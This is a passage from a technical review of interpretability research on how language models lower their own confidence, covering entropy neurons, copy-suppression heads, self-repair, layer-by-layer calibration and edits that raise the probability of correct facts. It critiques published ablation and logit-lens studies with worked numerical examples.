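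This design shows how entropy neurons act, but not whether they improve predictions. Both effects are averages of the absolute change in loss, so a rise and a fall count the same. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.2 on half of the tokens and lowered it by 0.2 on the other half, its total effect would be 0.2, even though the average loss would not change.

### What happens on right and wrong predictions

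Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in the last layer, counting layers from 0). They capped its activation at its average and recorded how much the loss on each token rose or fell. The cap slightly lowered the loss where the model had already predicted the right token, but raised it by a larger amount where the model had confidently predicted a wrong one. In one passage, the model confidently predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", as in "mesotherapy". The text continued differently, and the neuron's high activation kept the loss from spiking.

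The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, showed the same pattern. Capping it lowered entropy, which reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased it on incorrect ones. The mechanism is therefore not unique to GPT-2, but capping any component that flattens the distribution would produce the same pattern.

Evidence about what activates the neuron is more informative. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text to make sequences of 200 tokens. Models handle such repetition with induction heads, attention heads that find the previous occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. During the second copy, GPT-2 small's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. Capping neuron 11.2378 cut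 entropy by up to 70%. Capping two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, raised entropy slightly, so not all entropy neurons lower confidence.

The researchers also traced what activates neuron 11.2378. Disabling the induction head L5H1 (layer 5, head 1) by making it attend only to the first token of the text significantly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. The neuron therefore lowers confidence in response to the copying of repeated text. This mostly increases the loss in the artificial sequences, where the copied token is always right, but it can help in ordinary writing, where a repeated phrase may end differently the second time. The entropy results were consistent in 1,000 natural web passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase.

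### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

A model that can't tell which token comes next can still do fairly well by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency in text overall. Stolfo and colleagues counted tokens in the public training text of Pythia 410M and measured how far the model's predictions were from these frequencies. The less confident the model was, the closer its predictions were to the frequencies.

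They then looked for neurons that control this distance, and called them token frequency neurons. Such a neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of each token's log frequency to that token's logit. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, adding a tenth of the log frequency to every logit doubles the odds of the common token relative to the rare one, because 1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2. In a test similar to the one for entropy neurons, the researchers ablated a neuron while keeping the logits' component along the frequency direction fixed, and much of the neuron's effect on the loss disappeared.

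Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M raises entropy and moves the output towards the token frequency distribution. Unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Ablating the neuron lowered the loss on correct predictions.

Lv and colleagues removed a push towards frequent tokens in GPT-2 small because it favoured words like "a" over the name of a capital. By contrast, removing neuron 23.417 would make common words more probable at the expense of rarer ones such as "Canberra". Components that lower confidence can therefore differ in whether they favour or suppress rare answers. Removing a token frequency neuron can also change which token is most probable.

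### GPT-2 without normalization

If entropy neurons work through the normalization, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the normalization's divisor, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they changed one normalization step at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. As a control, they gave other copies the same extra training but left the normalization in place.

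The researchers ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in three versions of GPT-2 Medium, using 1,000 passages. In the original model, this cut entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. The effects were smaller in the control copy. In the model without normalization, neither measure changed, although the neurons still had their large weights and wrote into the same directions. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect entropy through normalization.

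A well-trained model should show a change as small as 0.1% even if the neurons matter. When the logits have the best overall scale, average loss is at its minimum and therefore flat, but entropy is not flat, so a small change of scale shifts entropy noticeably and loss very little. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating any one of the three neurons raised the loss, which favours keeping them. However, they describe their measure as similar to the total effect of Stolfo and colleagues, which counts falls in loss as well as rises, so the size of any net benefit is uncertain.

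The models without normalization were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and ECE rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The entropy neurons cannot account for all of this change, because removing normalization changes the input to every layer. The researchers checked this in GPT-2 Small by ablating the top three neurons in the control copy. Its entropy then matched that of the model without normalization, but the losses still differed by about 2%.

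GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four at 1.5 billion parameters, complicates the picture. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three entropy neurons changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, though their wording leaves it unclear which direction that was. Their measurements on XL also allow a check of its overall scale:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | ECE |
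|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Extra training only | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Without normalization | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

Loss minus entropy equals the slope of the loss as all logits are scaled up together, because the normalizing term they share cancels, leaving the model's expected logit minus the actual token's logit. The slope would be zero if the overall scale were right for this text. It is positive in all three rows, so the original model was already overconfident on these passages, which came from a different collection than its training text, and sharpening it further would have raised the loss. Extra training alone accounts for most of the increase in the slope, so someone comparing the models without the control copy would have wrongly attributed that part to the missing normalization.

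### Entropy neurons and false statements in the prompt

The experiments on repeated text suggest that removing entropy neurons should make a model copy more from its prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They took the most probable token as the answer and classed it as copied from the prompt ("Italy"), remembered from training ("France") or neither ("Spain"). In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they set the entropy neurons to their average activations and counted how many answers changed class. They then repeated the ablation with 100 random sets, each containing the same number of other neurons.

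| Model | All answers that changed group | Neither → copied (random sets) | Remembered → copied (random sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Switching off the entropy neurons changed more answers than at least 98% of the random sets did in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and about 91% of them in the other two models. This effect is specific, given that entropy neurons make up at most 0.2% of the last layer's neurons. It is also small, since at most one answer in a hundred changed group.

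Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying in favour of remembered knowledge. The table supports the claim about inhibiting copying better than the claim about favouring remembered knowledge. In every model except Mistral-7B, the answers that turned into copies came mostly from the "neither" group. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons turned fewer remembered answers into copies than ablating random neurons did. In Llama-3-8B, it also turned 3.1% of the "neither" answers into remembered ones, compared with 0.1% for random sets, so the ablation brought out some remembered answers as well as copied ones.

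These changes also limit the claim that entropy neurons don't affect answers. Final-layer neurons can affect later positions only through the tokens the model generates, and uniform scaling never changes the most probable token, so every answer that changed group must reflect an effect on individual logits. Removing entropy neurons would therefore mostly sharpen the distribution but also change a few answers. Whether those answers improve depends on the prompt. Copying from the prompt was wrong in this test because the prompts were false, but it would be right if the prompt contained an accurate document.

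The choice of replacement value mattered far more than the choice of neurons. Setting the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B to a value near the top of their range moved 99.5% of the answers to another group, while setting them to their average value moved 0.5%.

### An attention head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can lower confidence too, and more selectively than entropy neurons. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head L10H7 in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has already appeared. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

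To see how typical this is, the researchers ablated the head on a large sample of web text. They examined cases from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, which accounted for half of its reduction in loss. In 80% of these cases, the head was suppressing a token that the model was about to copy. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

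Ablating the head raises the average loss by less than half a percent, as the plot covers losses only from 3.030 to 3.044. This is still more direct evidence of usefulness than the absolute changes measured for entropy neurons, because it is a net effect over ordinary text.

The same head looks harmful in a narrower test. Researchers often test GPT-2 small on sentences that end just before the name of a recipient. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, John and Mary visit a shop, Mary hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The right answer is "John", which three attention heads copy from earlier in the sentence. L10H7 responds to this copying as it does to any other, by lowering the logit of "John", but not by enough to change the model's answer. Earlier studies of such tasks had found heads that consistently made the right answer less likely, but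 could not explain why. Copying is always correct on these sentences, so restraining it can only do harm. Likewise, dampening confidence can only do harm in a test made up entirely of facts that the model gets right.

McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration. Most heads lower entropy and increase overconfidence, but L10H7 and two similar heads raise entropy and reduce overconfidence, with L10H7 having the largest effect. (A sentence in their appendix says that removing L10H7 makes the model underconfident, which contradicts their plot.) They do not claim that this is why the head exists. It may have formed to correct overconfidence in general, or to correct crude copying by earlier layers, with better calibration as a by-product. It may also compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which favours repeating the current token. That cannot be the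 whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models that use separate matrices.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, can distort the results of all these experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated during factual recall, another layer compensated. It also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the most likely token. When an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers suppress it less, so the final output changes less than expected.

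Copy suppression is one case of this. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy "John" and measured how much each later head made up for the loss. L10H7 and a second suppressing head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they no longer had a copied name to suppress. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which copied the name more strongly once the first three were gone. The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other, so if L10H7 no longer suppresses a copied token, L11H10 often does. Removing only L10H7 to get more confident answers would therefore help less than the head's normal effect suggests.

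The normalization adds a passive kind of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains that removing a head's output can make the residual stream shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining logits. Removing a component can thus sharpen the distribution even if the component has nothing to do with confidence. A rise in confidence after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component dampens confidence, unless the rise is compared with the effect of ablating other components, such as the random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues and Tighidet and colleagues used.

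### Larger models and factual statements

The ablations are good causal evidence that GPT-2 and some other small base models contain parts that lower confidence, and that at least one of these parts improves predictions of ordinary text. They are much less useful for deciding how a current assistant should answer factual questions. Stolfo and colleagues did not test question answering and list it as future work. Tighidet and colleagues used factual prompts but did not compare confidence with accuracy. The largest models in either study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use today.

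*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes closer to the practical question. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for more than half of the verdict.

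The researchers varied the core's signal in steps and measured how other parts of the network responded. They describe the strength of the signal by a number λ. It is 1 when the core has its normal activation, 0 when its activation is halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

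contribution of r = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r measures how a later component responds to the core. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they pushed harder against the verdict as the core pushed harder for it. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. When they reversed the core's signal in the Qwen model and then amplified the reversal, the contribution of one counterweight went from its normal value of −5.7 to +8.7.

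On this account, the counterweights oppose the core all the time, and much of self-repair happens because ablating the core leaves them nothing to oppose. The passive effect of normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked. The base versions of the four models responded in the same way, so the counterweights are not a product of post-training.

The scale λ also shows why different ablations can disagree. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to their average, 2, on both statements removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 is supposed to be a neutral deletion, but 0 is below even the false statement's value, so this would push the model towards "false" on both statements. The size of this push varies from one pair to the next, and the experimenter does not choose it.

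A counterweight is a component that dampens a post-trained model's confidence in its factual judgements, so a developer might want to remove it. But components commonly oppose the favoured answer. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Oskin of 18 models, in which the total push against the predicted token was typically seven times the push for it. Ahmad and colleagues also kept only pairs of statements that the model judged correctly, 478 to 598 pairs per model. As with "John" and "Mary", any component that opposed the verdict was therefore necessarily opposing a right answer. To find out whether counterweights keep verdicts calibrated, someone would also have to test removing them on statements that the model misjudges.

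## Layer-by-layer measurements of confidence

Switching off one neuron or head at a time can miss a correction that many components make together. Joshi and colleagues instead read predictions from the residual stream after every layer of four open models and compared confidence with accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy levelled off before the last layers, and calibration got worse, then improved again just before the output. An edit meant to produce firmer answers would also act in these last layers.

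### What the logit lens computes

The final logits depend on the stream after layer ℓ, written h_ℓ, plus the updates u that the remaining layers add to it. The logit lens leaves those updates out:

final logits = W · Norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L)

logit lens at layer ℓ = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalization. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the remaining updates to zero. In a model whose last layer is 31, the reading at layer 28 is therefore exactly what the model would output with layers 29, 30 and 31 zero-ablated.

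The reading at layer 28 correctly predicts what deleting the later layers would do. Taking it as a measure of how confident the network "already was" at that layer is an interpretation, because the network never answers from layer 28 in ordinary use.

### The rise and fall of calibration error

Joshi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so that each answer is a single letter whose probability is easy to read. Their main test was MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. At each layer they computed accuracy, ECE and the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

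Phi-2's accuracy stays near the guessing rate of 25% until layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. ECE then goes through the confidence correction phase mentioned earlier, rising and falling while accuracy barely changes. Plots of confidence against accuracy show that the error is overconfidence. The other three models follow a similar course:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
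|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Llama-3-8B reaches its final accuracy ten layers earlier than Llama-2-7B, yet calibration error peaks at layer 27 or 28 in both. The timing of the peak therefore has little to do with when a model reaches its final accuracy. Either the last few layers of these models have a similar function, or the logit lens is inaccurate at the same layers in all of them.

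The pattern is much less clear outside MMLU. On tests of grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy kept improving gradually through the late layers, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate gains in calibration from gains in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions, they found persistent underconfidence. As described earlier, ECE would also fall if the last layers only moved every confidence towards the overall success rate. AUROC or Brier scores at each layer would show whether the layers preserve discrimination.

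Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three instruction-tuned models whether news articles were real or fake and found the same rise and fall in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B finished with 87% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016.

Singh and colleagues then tested the models on fake stories rewritten in the style of outlets such as CNN and real stories rewritten in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but confidence stayed high, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. The late layers do not detect errors as such. Their correction suits familiar text and can fail when a misleading style makes the model wrong more often. Singh and colleagues caution that the rewritten articles may be unusual enough to disrupt any task.

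### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues next looked for the change in the residual stream that accompanies the improvement. With A_i as the stream after layer i, they scaled each of Phi-2's last three updates to length 1 and averaged them:

c_i = (A_i − A_(i−1)) / ‖A_i − A_(i−1)‖

ĉ = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3

They call ĉ the calibration direction. In an appendix, they instead say they found it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Adding a small positive multiple of ĉ to the stream lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. They computed the direction from humanities questions, but it also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

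Directions extracted from three other models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, gave no consistent improvement, even though all three show the rise and fall in ECE. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the correction may be common but encoded differently from model to model.

The success in Phi-2 also has two more mundane possible explanations. First, adding almost any vector can lengthen the stream, and the normalization then shrinks the logits, which helps an overconfident model. Adding random vectors of the same length would help test this. Second, ĉ approximates what the last layers normally contribute, which the logit lens leaves out. Adding it at an earlier layer could therefore make that layer's reading look more like the final output, even if there is no separate control for confidence. An improvement in the model's actual output is thus better evidence than an improvement in the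 intermediate readings.

### Cutting the smallest singular values

Entropy neurons lower confidence by writing into directions that the unembedding almost ignores. To test whether those directions matter for calibration, Joshi and colleagues removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding. Accuracy hardly changed. Expected calibration error fluctuated slightly, with no clear trend, and in the middle layers calibration improved in some places and worsened in others. Maximum calibration error fluctuated more, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that these directions play a supporting role.

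Removing these directions need not make the model much more confident, even if hedging depends on them. Entropy neurons act mainly through the normalization, which comes before the unembedding. Cutting the unembedding's smallest singular values discards the neurons' own output, which contributed almost nothing to the logits, but by then the normalization has already shrunk everything else.

The truncation therefore leaves the main effect of entropy neurons in place. Removing that effect would require deleting the ignored directions from the residual stream before normalization, or holding the normalization divisor fixed. The truncation does show that Phi-2's calibration depends little on the small direct contribution these directions make to the logits through the unembedding.

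Entropy neurons may still explain only part of the correction. The correction extends over about three layers, but the neurons Stolfo and colleagues studied are in the last layer. Joshi and colleagues also found that ĉ is spread across both the strong and weak directions of the unembedding.

### Could the lens create the overconfidence?

Pretraining scores only the final output, so layer 28 need not store its predictions in the form that the unembedding reads. Belrose and colleagues identify two ways this can distort the logit lens. First, the remaining layers may add a similar update on every input, which the network may rely on but the lens leaves out. Second, the representation drifts from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the last one. The documentation for their software, *Tuned Lens*, adds that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched. The normalization cancels a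 uniform stretch, but stretching only the directions that separate the answer letters would change the apparent confidence.

The distortion can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence at most layers. By comparison, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

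The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues trained these translators to match the model's final output, leaving the model itself unchanged. The resulting predictions had much less bias and lower perplexity, a measure of average log loss, than those from the logit lens. The researchers did not measure ECE, so their results show that the logit lens can mislead but not that it produced the peak in Phi-2.

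Repeating the measurements on Phi-2 with a tuned lens would help, but it would not fully settle whether layers 29 to 31 correct overconfidence. The lens's translator can rescale the logits, and its training rewards it for matching the final layer's confidence. If those layers do correct overconfidence, a tuned lens at layer 28 could learn to make the same correction and hide their effect.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. From the middle layers onwards, the final decoder ranked cases as well as decoders trained separately for each layer, but its balanced accuracy, which depends on where the decision threshold falls, was much lower. An artefact in Phi-2 could look similar, with the correct letter ranked first but given an inaccurate probability.

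On the other hand, the distortion seems to shrink near the output, where ECE peaks. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The tuned lens gave the right token 8.2 percentage points more often after the seventh layer, but only 2.9 points more often after the eleventh. The comparison did not cover confidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made no significant difference to the results, but this exploratory check used only 100 prompts and did not examine calibration.

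Interventions can check lens results without relying on a lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to show that models first move the available options to the top of the ranking and choose between them in later layers. They then copied activations from a sentiment question into the processing of an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition that the tuned lens had indicated. This supports the tuned-lens finding about when a choice forms, but a similar test of confidence is missing.

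### Other definitions, languages and kinds of question

The shape of the curve also depends on which answer the confidence refers to. Joshi and colleagues score each layer on the answer to which that layer gives the highest probability. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks the probability that each layer gives to the model's final answer. By this measure, the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B on English MMLU questions improved steadily through to the output, with no late peak in calibration error. The two measures differ most when an intermediate layer gives high probability to an answer other than the model's final one. The studies also used different prompts and model versions, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole discrepancy.

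For most other languages, Zhou and colleagues found that a layer shortly before the last was better calibrated than the output. Across the non-English languages, Llama's final confidence averaged 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. Excessive dampening in the late layers would produce this kind of underconfidence, though the researchers do not isolate a cause. They suspect that the final layer has specialized in English. A correction that helps in one language could therefore do harm in another.

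The pattern of settling on an answer and then correcting the confidence may also be less general than it looks in multiple-choice tests. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined factual errors that models made with at least 95% confidence. The favoured token became final only after about 85% of the network's depth, and the distributions were diffuse before that. When models recall facts in free text, there may be no long stretch of layers in which the answer is settled and only the confidence changes.

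Trained probes show yet another pattern across layers. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained probes to predict how far each option's probability was from the correct value, and used the predictions to adjust the probabilities. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, probes on layers 17 to 21 helped most. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports the best calibration from representations in roughly layers 16 to 24. These probes learn from correct answers, so they measure how much information about correctness a layer contains. A middle layer can contain a lot of this information and still give badly calibrated probabilities when the unembedding is applied to it directly.

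### Taking an answer from an earlier layer

Some systems save computation through early exit, taking a token from an intermediate layer once the token's probability passes a threshold. Overconfidence at that layer affects these systems in the same way whether it comes from the network's computation or from a mismatch with the unembedding, because they act on the probability in either case. Joshi and colleagues warn that intermediate layers can be accurate but poorly calibrated. A threshold makes this problem worse because it stops the computation when the probability is high, including when it is too high.

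Designers of these systems have had to deal with this problem. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found frequent overconfidence in wrong answers at earlier layers and allowed exits only in the second half of the network. *SpecBound* (2026) uses a higher temperature in shallow layers, so a token needs a larger lead to pass the same threshold. Waiting until the favoured answer stops changing can't reliably replace calibrated confidence. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones, but most of the correlations were weak.

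Errors also accumulate when a model writes more than one token. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) took every token from the middle of a 24-layer model. Perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, and the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Early exit therefore needs a fallback to the full network and a separate calibration check at every layer where it may stop.

A system can run the whole network and keep its final answer, but take the confidence from an earlier layer. Zhou and colleagues tried this across 15 languages, using separate validation questions to choose one layer. For Llama, ECE fell from 22.4% to 14.3% and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71, so the earlier layer separated right answers from wrong ones better than the output did. Rescaling the final confidence could not have achieved this. For Aya, a model built for multilingual use, ECE fell from 24.4% to 17.6%, but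 AUROC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.67.

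## Edits that raise the probability of correct facts

Removing the dampening in the last layer changes the model's output, whereas reading confidence from an earlier layer leaves its answers unchanged. The idea of removing the dampening goes back to Lv and colleagues' study of how models recall facts.

Their main test put 15 countries into 15 sentence templates, which gave 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". A second test asked for the developers of products such as Photoshop. They studied three sizes of GPT-2, the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT, and Llama-2-7B with its chat version. They report that the last layer lowers the probability of the right answer in all of these models, and they call this drop universal.

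### How the last layer lowers the right answer

Two heads near the output of GPT-2 small, the copy-suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 described earlier, make the right capital less likely. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from these heads' outputs, the capital's probability rose only slightly, because the heads mainly suppress the country's name. Blocking other heads one at a time did not remove the drop in the capital's probability either, so the researchers looked for an effect that many heads produce together.

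Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt. Some of these heads promote frequent tokens, and others promote letters and word fragments unrelated to the question, although researchers usually regard such heads as idle. To block these effects, Lv and colleagues masked the last layer's attention so that each position could attend only to itself.

The last MLP lowers the capital's probability further. To find out how, the researchers used regression to approximate the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector b, the intercept:

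MLP output ≈ b + w_0 a_0 + … + w_11 a_11 + w_r r

Here a_0 to a_11 are the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, and r is the stream entering the layer. In GPT-2 small, b pointed in nearly the same direction as an "average" token, which is the mean of all the unembedding vectors weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text. Their cosine similarity was 0.933, where 1 means the same direction. The second countermeasure subtracted b from the stream.

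| Average probability of the right capital, GPT-2 small | Unedited | Attention masked | Attention masked and b subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last layer's attention | 13.41% | 31.68% | 31.68% |
| Final output | 5.53% | 15.51% | 25.93% |

The main text of the paper reports a rise in probability from 5.53% to 25.93%, but the appendix starts from 15.51%. These figures are consistent if 15.51% is the probability after masking alone, which is the assumption used in the table. In that case, masking multiplies the probability by 2.8, and subtracting b multiplies it by another 1.7.

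Lv and colleagues call this account of the MLP anecdotal, and its support is uneven even within the GPT-2 family. They projected b onto the plane spanned by the vectors for the capital and the average token, then compared the result with the direction from the capital to the average token. The similarity was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large, but relatively small in GPT-2 small.

The masking step does not carry over to Llama-2-7B, where only one head in the last layer is largely idle and the heads together make the right capital more likely. The last MLP still suppresses the right capital, and subtracting the part of b that lies in this plane reduces the suppression. The drop may be widespread, but its causes differ between models.

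### Doubt about the wording and doubt about the fact

Lv and colleagues interpret the drop as protection against overconfidence, but their measurements cannot test this. They recorded the probability of true answers, not accuracy, calibration error or the probability of wrong answers. An edit that raised the probability of every city, right or wrong, would have looked just as successful.

Much of the missing probability also went to words that do not answer the question, such as "not". The invented figures below illustrate this with an edit that multiplies the probability of every city name by the same factor.

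| Next token after "The capital of Australia is" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| not | 46% | 34% |
| a | 28% | 21% |
| located | 18% | 13% |
| Canberra | 6% | 24% |
| Sydney | 1.5% | 6% |
| Melbourne | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Canberra's share of the three cities** | **75%** | **75%** |

Before the edit, the model gives Canberra a probability of only 6%, but this is 75% of the total probability it gives to cities, so there is little uncertainty about which city is correct. The edit quadruples the probabilities of both Canberra and Sydney and leaves Canberra's share unchanged. If the model had started with 6% on Canberra and 18% on Sydney, the uncertainty would have been about the fact itself, and the same edit would have mostly added probability to the wrong answer.

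The parts that Lv and colleagues removed carry little information about the question. Subtracting b changes each token's logit by the same amount on every prompt, apart from the rescaling in the final normalization. This can favour city names over "not", but it moves "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" by the same amount whichever country the prompt names. The idle heads copy from the first token, which in "As we all know, the capital of Australia is" contains nothing about Australia, because a position can draw only on the text up to that point. The heads can vary how much they attend to that token, but they copy the same content from it for every country.

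These components therefore seem to favour common words in general more than they respond to doubt about a particular capital. They also don't suppress right answers specifically. The effects of changing the prompt support this reading. The rewording that favoured "located" also lowered the probability of the capital, and adding one or two example sentences removed the difference between the two phrasings.

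Llama-2-7B assigns the right capital an average probability of 29.11%, and its chat version assigns it 76.60%. Lv and colleagues suggest that chat training taught the model that people want the name of the city rather than a safe continuation. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a developer who edits an assistant has less of this hedging to remove.

A better test would add up the probability the model gives to all cities, compare each city's share of that total before and after the edit, and include countries whose capital the model gets wrong. If the edit revealed hidden knowledge, the correct city's share would rise, including on some questions where the model had ranked another city first.

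### How much accuracy sharpening can add

Some dampening components, such as entropy neurons, mainly rescale the logits. Removing such a component cannot change the text at temperature 0, but it can affect a system that compares an answer's probability with a threshold, for example to decide whether to show the answer.

Sharpening can raise accuracy when answers are sampled. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 70 of them. On those 70, sampling picks the preferred answer 70% of the time, which gives 49 right answers on average. On the other 30, the right answer has at most the remaining 30% of the probability, which adds at most 9 more on average. Sampling therefore gets 49 to 58 questions right on average, compared with 70 if the model always gave its preferred answer.

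| Expected right answers out of 100 | Sampling at 0.70 | Sampling after sharpening to 0.95 | Always taking the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 70 questions where the preferred answer is right | 49 | 66.5 | 70 |
| From the other 30 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **49 to 58** | **66.5 to 68** | **70** |

The gain can be large, but a developer can get it without editing the model. Always taking the preferred answer gets 70 right, and lowering the temperature gets as close to that as the developer likes. With two possible answers, a temperature of about 0.29 raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.95. The developer can also set a different temperature for each task, while a change to the weights applies to all of them.

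Sharpening can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its preferred answer on each of 100 two-answer questions, but that answer is correct on only 40 of them. Sampling from the model's probabilities would get 48 right on average, while always choosing the preferred answer would get 40.

### When an edit can change the answer

An edit can change the answer at temperature 0 only if it raises some logits relative to others. Suppose the edit changes the logit of the right answer by d_right and that of the leading wrong answer by d_lead. The right answer overtakes the leader when

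d_right − d_lead > z_lead − z_right

If Sydney has 40% and Canberra 30%, the gap on the right-hand side is ln(40/30), or about 0.29, so a small relative boost is enough.

In the wording example, an edit can do something that a lower temperature cannot. "Not" has the highest probability, so lowering the temperature makes "not" more likely. A stronger edit of the same kind would put "Canberra" first, so the model would name a city, but Canberra was already the city it ranked highest. A prompt with an example sentence can have a similar effect.

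A fixed shift such as subtracting b can also change which city ranks first, which can correct an answer or introduce an error. Suppose the shift raises the logit of "Canberra" by 0.5 relative to "Sydney" on every prompt. When Sydney leads by less than 0.5, the shift puts Canberra first, which corrects the answer if the question is about Australia's capital but introduces an error if it is about Australia's largest city. An average probability does not show how many answers were corrected and how many became wrong, so a test of the edit has to count both.

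### Confidence in edited facts

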